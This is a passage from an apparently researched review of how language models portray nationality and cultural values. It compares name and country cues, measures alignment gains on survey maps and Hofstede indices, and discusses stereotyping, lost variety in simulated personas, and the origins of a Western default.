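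With nationality labels, Claude Haiku wrongly picked one of the two people 62% of the time, and about 73% of those picks matched the stereotype. With names, it was wrong almost as often (59%), but only about 58% of those picks matched. An even split would be 50%, so the tilt towards the stereotype fell from 23 percentage points to 8, about a third of its original size. Across the six models in the study, names preserved between about a sixth and a half of the tilt. Names therefore gave the models some of the same information as nationality labels, but the models used it less. The models were judging other people, so the proportions may differ when a model speaks as the person.

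For values, the most direct comparison of cues is in *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis that placed eight models on the Inglehart-Welzel map and compared them with eight countries. Names changed the models' answers, but less reliably than stating the country did. Even stating the country worked much better for some models and countries than for others.

Together, these studies suggest that, roughly, stating the country is usually the strongest cue, a local word can come close on simple factual questions, and a first name is weaker. This order doesn't always hold. Miao and colleagues also asked models to describe times and quantities, for example whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening". Two local details changed 5.6% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers, while stating the country changed 2.6%. Gemini 3.1 responded slightly more to the stated country. The local details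 also changed more of the conversation's wording than stating the country did, which may explain some of their effect. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of indicating a person's background in seven models. The results were highly correlated overall, but the choice of cue could still change a study's conclusions about bias.

### Emigrants and people with more than one country

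Many names are common in several countries. In the study by Pawar and colleagues, the name Maria led to suggestions from Mexico most often, with a score of 11.5%, followed by the United States and Italy at about 9% each. Peru scored 2.0% and Portugal 0.8%, so a Portuguese user called Maria would be far more likely to get Mexican suggestions than Portuguese ones. Ali was associated most strongly with Turkey, then with Iran, Morocco and Egypt.

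Even a name with a clear origin may be weak evidence of where someone grew up. Pelosio and colleagues point out that Mohammed is now one of the most registered names in the United Kingdom. If a prompt describes an accountant called Mohammed who lives in Birmingham, a model might give him a Middle Eastern background because of his name, even though his city suggests a British one. He could have been born in Britain or the Middle East, and could hold two passports.

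The usual ways of stating a country do not settle this either. Veselovsky and colleagues wrote "I live in", which describes an emigrant's present home. Khanuja and colleagues, like Miao and colleagues, wrote "I am from", which an emigrant might use for the country they left. Tao and colleagues wrote "born in Thailand and living in Thailand", which is clearer but leaves emigrants out.

Which country matters also depends on the question. A Turkish accountant in Berlin needs German tax rules and prices in euros, but her views on religion might owe more to her childhood in Turkey. Combining cues can change how a model judges the same person. *Name of Thrones* reports that models gave East and Southeast Asian students higher status when they had Western first names, especially girls. A model that treats each name as evidence of one nationality cannot represent these students well. Most of the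 tests have the same weakness because they assign each name or conversation to a single country.

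## How far does naming a country move a persona's answers?

A country prompt can change a model's answers a lot without making them more accurate. When Luther and Brown told GPT-5 that it was an average person from Iran, rather than just an average person, its six Hofstede scores changed by 299.5 points in total, but their distance from Iran's published scores only went from 201.6 to 202.7.

A study of country prompts therefore needs two measurements. One is the movement, which is the distance between the model's answers with and without the country. The other is the alignment gain:

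alignment gain = distance from people's answers before − distance after

The gain cannot exceed the movement, and the two are equal only if the answers move straight toward the target without passing it. A negative gain means that naming the country made the match worse.

### Country prompts on the Inglehart-Welzel map

Tao and colleagues asked their five OpenAI models the ten map questions again, this time telling them to answer as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories.

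| Model | Average distance, no country | Average distance, country named | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

In the three later models, naming the country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries and closed 35% to 39% of the average distance. GPT-3 came closer to 80% of countries, but its average distance fell by only 0.28, so the share of countries that improve is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. Even GPT-4o's average gain of 0.85 is well below the 2.4 units that one model moved after a change of tone in Nguyen and Ahmad's study.

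The averages also combine very different outcomes. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Its answers moved about 2 units farther from Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland, which its default answers had matched well.

GPT-4o's answers were already within 0.20 of Finland's, so naming the country could not have brought them much closer, but that doesn't explain why the match got so much worse. The answers ended up 2.43 from Finland's, so they moved at least 2.43 − 0.20 = 2.23 units. For Jordan, they moved at most 4.10 + 0.36 = 4.46 units. Naming Finland therefore moved the answers at least half as far as naming Jordan did, even though Finland required almost no change and Jordan required a large one. On these ten questions, a user who wanted GPT-4o to answer like a typical Finn would have done better to leave the nationality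 out.

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with the five open-weight models from the study of occupations. They put a sentence such as "You are a citizen of Jordan" before each question. This reduced the distances in all five models, though the distances for some countries stayed large.

The researchers also used software to search for a better instruction. One model proposed instructions, the model under test answered the ten questions with each of them, and the software kept the one that brought the answers closest to the survey results for a training set of countries. The researchers then tested it on countries outside that set. The best version of this method worked better than the handwritten sentence in every model except Llama 3.3. With it, gpt-oss-120B's answers were 4.289 units closer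 to Jordan's survey results than they had been with no country named, but only 0.142 units closer to those of the United States. The search used the same ten questions as the final test, so the instruction may not help as much with other questions.

Even with newer models, naming a country still tends to move answers only part of the way towards that country's. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) covers nine countries at the edges of the cultural map, such as Ghana, Japan and Sweden, plus the United Kingdom. When Gemma 4 31B was asked to answer as a typical human, its answers fell among those of the Catholic European countries. Prompts that named a country moved its answers towards that country's, but not all the way.

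The same team found that models usually predict a country's average answers better from descriptions of people's values than from the country's name. They turned real respondents' answers to the map questions into short descriptions of each person's values, then asked twelve models to answer other survey questions as those people. The improvement over naming the country was largest for countries such as Ghana. Adding nationality to these descriptions made only a modest difference. The method needs survey data from the country, though, which a user who types "a Ghanaian accountant" doesn't have.

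### Mentioning a country, role-playing and predicting

The wording of a country prompt also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four framings of the same survey questions:

- The question in the local language, with no country.
- A statement about the user, such as "I am from Egypt."
- A persona: "Answer as if you are from Egypt."
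- A request for a prediction: "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"

Researchers gave 101 World Values Survey (WVS) questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The prompts covered 13 pairs of language and country: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; and the main language of the survey for India, Russia and China. Each model answered every question once for each pair under each of four framings, which gave 21,008 answers (101 questions × 13 pairs × 4 models × 4 framings).

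The gap before is the distance between the bare model's answer in English and the spread of people's answers in the country. The gap after is the same distance for the prompted answer. On questions with ordered options, the distance is based on steps along the scale, as in Liu and colleagues' measure, but here 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst. The table gives the results for the persona and the prediction, with the share of the gap closed calculated from the other columns.

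| Model | Framing | Gap before | Gap after | Movement | Gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Persona | 0.344 | 0.313 | 0.193 | 0.031 | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Prediction | 0.343 | 0.270 | 0.261 | 0.073 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Persona | 0.311 | 0.291 | 0.192 | 0.019 | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prediction | 0.312 | 0.293 | 0.209 | 0.019 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Persona | 0.368 | 0.309 | 0.216 | 0.059 | 16% |
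| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prediction | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.238 | 0.075 | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | Persona | 0.317 | 0.297 | 0.216 | 0.020 | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Prediction | 0.317 | 0.283 | 0.255 | 0.034 | 11% |

Naming a country moved GPT-5.4's persona answers by 0.193 on average but narrowed the gap by only 0.031, from 0.344 to 0.313. That reduction is 9% of the original gap and about a sixth of the movement. When GPT-5.4 predicted someone's answer instead of answering as a persona, it closed 21% of the gap, and the reduction was more than a quarter of the movement.

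These percentages make the models look worse than they were, because a single answer cannot match a population whose members disagree. Suppose 40% of people choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A model that picks the second option is one step away from 60% of people and two steps away from 10%. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 steps out of a possible 3, which gives a gap of 0.27. The first option would give 0.33, the third 0.40 and the fourth 0.67, so 0.27 is the smallest possible gap. A model that switches from the third option to the second has moved to the best answer but closes only a third of the gap.

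The prompt doesn't change this minimum, so subtracting it leaves the gain the same but raises the percentage. If the minimum averaged 0.20 across the survey (an invented figure), the avoidable gap would be 0.144 for GPT-5.4's persona and 0.143 for its predictions. The prompt would have closed 0.031 of the persona's gap, or 22%, and 0.073 of the predictions' gap, or 51%.

The scoring also rewards the most typical answer. On an ordered question, the median answer, with half the population on either side, scores best. A model that plays a believable Egyptian with an unusual opinion loses points. Asking how "someone from Egypt" would answer probably encourages a typical answer more than role-play does, which may partly explain why predictions scored higher.

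Prediction produced a larger gain than the persona did in all 13 language-country pairs for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen and in 7 for Claude. Claude's answers moved slightly more when it predicted than when it role-played, but its average gain was the same. Gemini's gain of 0.075 from prediction is the largest in the study, but Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions in that condition, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

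Every prompt ended by telling the model that, if unsure, it should choose the option that best matched "your view". That instruction conflicts with a request to predict someone else's view, and the predictions might have shown a larger advantage without it.

Telling a model where the user comes from moved its answers by 0.150 to 0.169, and the gains ranged from −0.007 for Qwen to 0.038 for Gemini. The prompt does not ask for a persona, so small gains do not count as a failure.

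In the study's first condition, which changed only the language, the answers moved between 55% and 71% as far as they did with a country persona, but came almost no closer to those of everyone the WVS had interviewed in that language. The gains were −0.034 for Qwen, −0.010 for Claude, −0.005 for GPT-5.4 and +0.012 for Gemini. This fits the earlier evidence that most of the change between languages has little to do with how the countries differ. It also suggests that the gains from the persona came mainly from naming the country, although the persona prompt changed the language, the role and the country at once.

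### When the model can give a spread of answers

A model that reports a percentage for each option can, in principle, match a divided population exactly. Daryani and colleagues asked four recent models for such percentages on the ten map questions, first for "a population of adults" and then for 40 named countries. They averaged ten replies to each question. Their map uses a different scale from Tao and colleagues', so distances can't be compared between the two studies.

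| Model | Distance, no country | Distance, country named | Movement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Naming the country closed 61% to 71% of the distance, and 70% to 83% of the movement reduced that distance. Placing every country at the centre of this map would give an average error of 0.40. All four models did worse than that when no country was named, and much better when it was.

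Several differences could explain why these results are so much stronger than Wedgwood and colleagues'. The models are newer, and they were able to express disagreement within a country. The map also averages several questions into each coordinate, so errors on different questions can cancel out, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues counted every error. Finally, these prompts asked about a population, so the results show what the models can estimate about a country, which may be more than they use when answering as a person from it.

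Some of the default remained even when the prompt named a country. Claude, GPT and Qwen placed countries too far towards self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 on average, while Gemini showed no such tilt. The models were most accurate for Iran (an average error of 0.09) and least accurate for Thailand (0.40). Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors. The survey round that best matched the models' picture of each country was, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, depending on the model. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference.

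### The countries and topics that moved most

Wedgwood and colleagues found, as did Tao and colleagues, that country prompts helped most where people's answers were far from the model's default. When the models predicted answers, Jordan showed the largest gain for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. GPT-5.4's gain averaged 0.114 over the three Arabic-speaking countries but was only 0.010 for Britain, 0.018 for Canada and 0.025 for the United States.

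Qwen's predictions for those last three countries were slightly worse than its default answers, with gains of −0.020, −0.030 and −0.012. About a quarter of its answers improved and about 40% got worse. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, obvious contrasts between countries better than fine distinctions between similar ones. If the default is already nearly Canadian and the prompt has to correct only a few answers, a Canadian accountant may therefore be harder to portray accurately than a Jordanian one.

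Answers about religion moved most reliably. On questions about religion and science, the gain from prediction was 0.187 for GPT-5.4 and Qwen and 0.175 for Gemini, more than twice the average across all topics. The questions that improved most included belief in God, the importance of God, freedom versus security, and the environment versus economic growth. Outside religion, GPT-5.4 improved most on redistribution and the state's responsibilities, and Gemini on the priority of work and material security.

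Questions about trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption were harder. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in India than people there reported, and it missed the unusually high trust reported in China. Qwen's predictions about trust and democracy were slightly worse than its default answers. A country prompt could therefore make the accountant's religiosity realistic but leave their opinion of the courts or the government wrong.

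The study also tested three models built for particular languages, and none of them outperformed GPT-5.4 or Gemini at prediction. Jais-2-8B, an Arabic model, moved slightly away from people's answers in the three Arabic-speaking countries, with a gain of −0.022. Airavata, a Hindi model, did about as well as Claude for India (0.031 against 0.032). YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, a Russian model, gained more than GPT-5.4 when it answered as a Russian (0.020 against 0.012), but it did worse than all four larger models when it predicted a Russian's answers. The Arabic and Russian models have only 8 billion parameters, so these results don't show whether training for a region would help a larger model.

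### The difference between a Saudi persona and an American one

Another way to test a country prompt is to compare two nationalities in the same model. *Calibrated to Whom?* gave JEV, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, 12 Saudi personas and 12 American ones matched by age and gender. For each Hofstede index, the paper subtracted the American score from the Saudi score and compared the result with the same difference in Hofstede's published scores. These are the results in English.

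| Index | Published difference | JEV's difference | Product | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +55 | +36.8 | 2,024 | −18.2 |
| Individualism | −66 | −73.6 | 4,858 | −7.6 |
| Masculinity | −2 | +9.6 | −19 | +11.6 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +15.5 | 527 | −18.5 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | −33.0 | −330 | −43.0 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −43.2 | 691 | −27.2 |

The products add up to 7,751, and the squares of the published differences add up to 8,897. Dividing the first sum by the second gives 0.87, so JEV covered 87% of the published difference in the right direction. This figure ignores movement in any other direction. To include it, the paper divides the square root of the sum of the squared errors, 58.8, by the length of the published difference, 94.3, which gives a discrepancy of 62%. A perfect match would give 0%, and a model that didn't distinguish Saudis from Americans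 would give 100%.

JEV's Saudi and American personas were 100.3 points apart, slightly more than the published 94.3, but some of that distance did not match the published differences. The largest error was in long-term orientation, where the published Saudi score is higher than the American one and JEV's was lower. The index is 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) plus a constant, and lower answers mean greater importance, pride or agreement. JEV's Saudi personas attached more importance to doing a friend a service (−0.48 on question 13) and were prouder of their nationality (−0.77 on question 19) than its American personas. Their answers to questions 14 and 22 differed little (−0.07 and −0.10). The Saudi score minus the American score is therefore 40 × (−0.41) + 25 × (−0.67), or about −33. Even if JEV had got this index exactly right, the errors on the other five would have left a discrepancy of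 about 42%.

The published scores are also an uncertain target, because they come from different samples, periods and versions of the questionnaire. A 2021 study of Saudi Arabia produced scores that differ from Hofstede's by about 56 points, nearly as much as JEV's total error. Different constants in the formulas may account for part of that gap. With the 2021 scores as the reference, JEV covered 104% of the difference, and the discrepancy was 69%.

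In Arabic, JEV covered only 62% of Hofstede's difference, but the discrepancy was 60%, about the same as in English. The two groups of personas were closer together in Arabic, only 73.0 points apart, which reduced the errors as well as the difference covered. The language of the questions mattered more than the language of the persona description. In a related version of the test, English questions gave 104% with an English description and 97% with an Arabic one, while Arabic questions gave 72% and 70%. For example, JEV's Saudi personas agreed more strongly than its American ones that rules should never be broken when the statement was in English, but the two groups hardly differed in Arabic. The study used only one Arabic translation, so its wording could be responsible.

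Adding other details to a persona weakened the effect of nationality. In English, JEV covered 96% of the published difference when the persona had only a country, 88% when it also had a gender or an age group, and 85% when it had all three. In Arabic, the figures were 81%, 64% and 57%. If other models behave the same way, a stated nationality will change the answers of a persona with a detailed biography less than the usual tests with "an average person" suggest.

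### French personas that resembled Americans

Luther and Brown gave eight models a country prompt for each of six countries. Seven models' answers came closer to those countries overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance from the countries fell from 1,037 to 792, while GPT-4.1's fell only from 1,015 to 978. Llama 3.1 was the exception, with its distance rising from 699 to 962. Across all eight, the average error per index fell from 28.1 points to 25.3.

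Naming the country failed most strikingly for France. The table shows each model's distance from France and from the United States before and after a prompt to be an average person from France.

| Model | From France, before | From France, after | From US, before | From US, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 172.6 | 199.2 | 97.9 | 143.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 153.1 | 208.7 | 52.1 | 59.9 |
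| GPT-4 | 99.8 | 128.7 | 195.2 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 154.5 | 214.3 | 107.8 | 135.3 |
| GPT-5 | 205.3 | 158.6 | 87.1 | 74.7 |
| Mistral Large | 224.3 | 211.9 | 192.1 | 131.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 81.6 | 189.2 | 181.3 | 162.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 218.8 | 178.0 | 114.2 | 105.2 |

All eight French personas were closer to the United States than to France, including the one from Mistral, a French company. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were much closer to France without the instruction to be French. GPT-5's French persona scored 92 on individualism, 39 on uncertainty avoidance and 31 on long-term orientation, compared with Hofstede's scores of 91, 46 and 26 for the United States.

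The paper concludes that every model shifted towards the United States, but by its own figures only five did. Both DeepSeek models and GPT-4.1 moved away from both countries. The prompt also brought GPT-5, Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4 closer to France, though they remained nearer to the United States. It is therefore too simple to say that the models portray the French as American, at least for some of them. As with the default answers, using other constants in the formulas could change which country is nearer.

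The models did not always portray Americans accurately either. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered as an average American, its distance from the United States rose from 52.1 to 98.3. Its French persona was closer to the United States, at 59.9.

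## Does a stated nationality give a realistic person or a stereotype?

A persona can move closer to a country's average answer and still be unrealistic. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 40% in another think an accountant should never contradict a superior (invented figures). If a model makes every accountant from the first country agree and every accountant from the second disagree, it exaggerates a real difference and loses the variety within each country. A persona's traits can also be wrong or out of date. In Daryani and colleagues' study, for example, the models' picture of a country best matched a survey from several years earlier.

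A user who asks for one accountant persona can't tell that variety has been lost, because the loss is visible only when the user asks for a hundred accountants and they all hold the same opinions.

### Exaggerated and flattened differences

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured whether personas from different countries differ as much as real people do. They had four open-weight models play 300 people from each of six countries, including Kenya, Germany and the United States, and answer six WVS questions. Some personas had only a country. Others had a profile built from a one-line description, or a long list of attributes covering personality, beliefs and lifestyle. The researchers then calculated how far each country's answers lay from the average of all six:

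divergence = average over questions and countries of D(country's answers, six-country average)

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of the distance that Durmus and colleagues used. Dividing the divergence between countries' personas by the divergence between their real people gives 100% if the personas differ as much as the people do. The table shows this percentage for two of the models, along with the average error, the divergence between a country's personas and its people.

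| Persona | Gemma-3-4B, error | Gemma-3-4B, country differences | Qwen3.5-27B, error | Qwen3.5-27B, country differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.402 | 289% | 0.247 | 439% |
| Profile from one line | 0.331 | 99% | 0.123 | 61% |
| Long list of attributes | 0.339 | 16% | 0.085 | 27% |

Across all four models and a second questionnaire about personality, country-only personas differed 184% to 501% as much as humans did, and the most detailed personas only 14% to 59% as much. Much of the exaggeration may come from the loss of variety within each country. In the invented example above, everyone from a country gives the majority's answer, so the accountants' divergence would be about 43 times the real one.

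The flattening occurred partly because the researchers drew the long lists of attributes without regard to country, so the Kenyan and German personas had much the same mix of beliefs. These personas still had the lowest error in most of the tests, so a model can score well on the usual measure while making everyone alike. Gemma's 99% doesn't guarantee realism either, since its personas differed by the right amount but gave very different answers from real people.

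Models tend to underestimate the differences between societies when researchers ask for a society's average instead of a persona's answer. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares model estimates with a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in 10 situations. When GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were asked for each society's average ratings, the estimated differences between societies were 43% to 49% of their real size.

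The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the real ratings at only 0.23 to 0.33. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. None of them found the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or Arabic. About 70% of the people surveyed were students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates.

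Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, found a similar narrowing on Hofstede's questionnaire, even though they used personas. Ten models answered as an average person from each of 20 countries. Averaged over the models, the simulated countries lay close together, near the middle of almost all six scales. Averaging probably brought them closer still, because opposite errors cancel out. India had the smallest error only because its published scores are near the global average, where the simulated countries clustered. After adjusting for this, the researchers ranked the United States first by a wide margin and India fourth.

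Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers compared the default ratings with people's real ratings, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. On everyday norms, the default therefore looks more like the models' estimates for the United States than like Americans' real ratings.

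### Moral values in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) tested how well models estimate the moral values of people in different countries. The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated statements from 1 to 5 on six values: care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, repeating each question ten times, and ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro. For each country, they measured a model's overall error as the straight-line distance between its six estimates and the six human averages.

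The GPT models overestimated the moral concerns of people in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those of people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers repeated the test in local languages with 4,666 people in nine countries, and then with a different theory of morality in 63 countries. Both times, the models represented non-Western populations poorly.

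The models underestimated how much people care about purity in most countries, and especially in less Westernised ones. These errors don't look like simple exaggeration, because a stereotype of Morocco as a traditional society would overstate concern for purity. A Moroccan persona built on such estimates would be too secular in its morals, as if it had kept some of the default despite its stated nationality.

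The size of the errors is less certain. The survey was online, so it may have reached unusually educated or well-connected people. Chae and colleagues also point out that differences between countries can partly reflect how people tend to answer questionnaires. If Nigerians tend to choose higher numbers than Canadians whatever the statement, a model could underestimate Nigerians' ratings even if it represented their moral views accurately.

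### Traits that come with the label

Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025), in *From Anger to Joy*, gave GPT-4o-mini and three small open models personas from 110 countries. For each persona, the models had to choose the main emotion that person would feel in each of 7,665 situations, which real people had described for an international survey published in 1994. The models chose shame more often for personas from Asia and the Pacific, fear and joy more often for African personas, and embarrassment and regret more often for Western personas.

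The stated reasons suggest where some of these differences come from. In one example, Llama 3.2 described reactions to a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house. Its Chinese persona reported shame because the argument went against Confucian values of family unity. Its Indian persona reported frustration and remarked that such discussions are common in India. Its American persona reported anxiety about the relationship and did not mention American culture. The model portrayed the American as an individual and the other two as representatives of their countries.

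The researchers compared the personas' answers with the emotions that real people from 16 of the countries had reported. The personas were accurate about joy, matching people in 85% to 98% of cases depending on the country, and fairly accurate about sadness. They did much worse on shame, matching people in 20% of cases for Australia and the United States, 34% for China, 50% for India and 65% for Malawi. A stereotype can also leave something out, as the Australian and American figures show. Australians had reported feeling ashamed in situations where the Australian personas usually gave a different emotion.

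Some wrong traits contradict the survey evidence. For example, models gave Japanese users less individualist advice, even though Japan's survey answers were the most individualist in the study.

Changing a persona's nationality can also alter traits that should stay the same. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) started with 12 fictional patients whose depression ranged from mild to severe. Clinicians had validated the English versions. Xu and Abdullah changed only the nationality and language, to Chinese and Mandarin, Bangladeshi and Bengali, or Indian and Hindi. Each patient then talked to a simulated therapist. Other models compared the conversations in pairs and judged which patient was more depressed.

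All five judges did best in English. GPT-4o-mini was right about 63 of the 66 pairs in English, 61 in Bengali, 58 in Hindi and 57 in Mandarin. Llama3-8B fell from 84% in English to 45% in Bengali, which is no better than guessing. The judges all read the same Bengali conversations, so the gap between GPT-4o-mini's 92% and Llama3-8B's 45% must come from the judges. The best judges' smaller losses could mean that the patients' symptoms had become less clear, or that these judges also read English best. No clinician or native speaker checked the conversations. The study gives good reason not to assume that a patient stays the same when translated, but it doesn't show how much the change of nationality contributed.

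### One persona and a whole population

Abels and colleagues found that models prompted with a country give much less varied answers than people do. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) measured this loss of variety using personas based on real WVS respondents from 12 countries. Given about 60 words on a respondent's age, sex, country and broad values, the models had to predict that person's answers to six other questions. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers.

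GPT-4o scored 0.58 and Claude Opus 4 scored 0.60. The most accurate model was a version of Llama 3.1 that Ziaei had trained further on survey answers. It predicted 57.9% of answers correctly but kept only half of their variety. It kept 11% of the variety for Nigeria, compared with 70% to 87% for the WEIRD countries.

Some of this loss is unavoidable when a model makes a single best guess, because two Nigerians with the same description get the same answer even if they disagree. Adding randomness to the model's choice of answers restored little of the variety. When Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1, only 3.7% of the predictions changed and the score went from 0.50 to 0.51, because the model was almost certain of one answer for each person.

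The variety of answers also depends on whether the researcher asks what people would personally do or what would be socially appropriate. An accountant may speak up in a meeting even though she thinks her colleagues expect silence. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) put both questions to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In one scenario, a diner in an American restaurant can tip 15% to 20% or just round up the bill.

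Brazilians and Indians were more willing to follow their own preferences than to call this appropriate. Americans and South Africans leaned slightly the other way. The gaps were modest, but they mean that a persona who always obeys local custom reflects only what people consider appropriate, not what they would do themselves. Participants also agreed with each other least about situations in their own country, so a persona with one firm view of "what Indians do" may resemble an outsider's idea of India more than an Indian's.

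The models did better at judging what was appropriate than at predicting what people would do. They often picked the majority's choice but were poor at recognising which situations divided people, with a best correlation of 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Giving the models a participant's country, age and gender did not reliably help. It reduced the error in the predicted share of people following their own preference from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen, but raised it from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek.

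### Why a national average can still be useful

Nationality carries information about people's opinions, and a model that ignored it would often be less accurate. In Ziaei's study, always guessing the most common answer across all 12 countries is right 52.6% of the time, while guessing the most common answer in each person's own country is right 63.2% of the time. The second rule is a complete stereotype, because it gives everyone in a country the same answer to a question, yet it beat all 16 models in the study. It had an unfair advantage over them, because Ziaei worked out the most common answers from the test data, but the 10-point difference between the two rules shows how much knowing a person's country can improve a guess.

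Models also get some group patterns right. Their personas matched people's reports of joy almost everywhere, and their estimates for kissing and flirting followed real differences between societies. In Daryani and colleagues' study, asking models for the spread of answers in a population also worked well.

Whether a typical answer is a fault depends on the task. A novelist who wants one believable Nigerian accountant loses little if the accountant holds common Nigerian opinions, provided they really are common. But a researcher who replaces a survey of Nigerians with a thousand copies of that accountant would find more agreement than exists among real Nigerians.

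### Western values and human rights

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, raise a possible downside of moving models away from Western values. They gave World Values Survey questions to five older models with no persona. They ranked countries by how closely each model's answers matched those of the country's respondents, and correlated this ranking with how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic the countries are. Three models then judged by majority vote whether each answer conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These verdicts matched human judgements on 91% of a sample of 150 answers.

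| Model | Correlation with "Western" | Correlation with "democratic" | Answers in conflict with human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflict with human rights. For example, BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. But the figure holds only against GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had the strongest overall alignment with WEIRD countries, yet its rate was almost the same as Qwen's. GPT-3.5 also had the highest rate of the five models when the judges used the Southeast Asian countries' human rights declaration instead.

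Five models are too few to separate values from general ability. A model that picked its answers at random would not resemble any particular country, so it would look less WEIRD. It would also agree with many discriminatory statements. BLOOM may just have been worse at answering questions. Some of the conflicts are also doubtful. GPT-4 answered "fairly often" to the survey item "Opposition candidates are prevented from running", and the judges counted this description of an abuse as a violation.

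Even so, some answers that make a default persona look Western are worth keeping. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 answered "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of Tajikistanis. A chatbot that advises people in Tajikistan should not become more tolerant of domestic violence to match the local survey.

A persona differs because it shows what somebody might think without recommending it. A Tajik accountant who says "never" is realistic, since almost a quarter of Tajikistanis give that answer, and so is one who answers differently. Zhou and colleagues did not test nationality personas, so their results cannot show whether stating a country makes a model more likely to endorse discrimination. Human rights are also no reason to assume that an accountant of unstated nationality is irreligious, trusts strangers or takes little pride in their country.

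## Where does the Western default come from?

Developers build a language model in stages, and a Western default could enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests and replies. In preference training, it learns to produce the kinds of replies that people or another model rated higher. Whoever writes the prompt can also add American assumptions.

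Companies rarely publish their training data, so most explanations of the default are inferences. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one part of training and hold the rest fixed. Comparisons of finished models from different companies provide weaker evidence because the models differ in many ways at once.

### Models made in China and India

Perhaps models have American values because American companies make them. If so, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, with ten American models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4.

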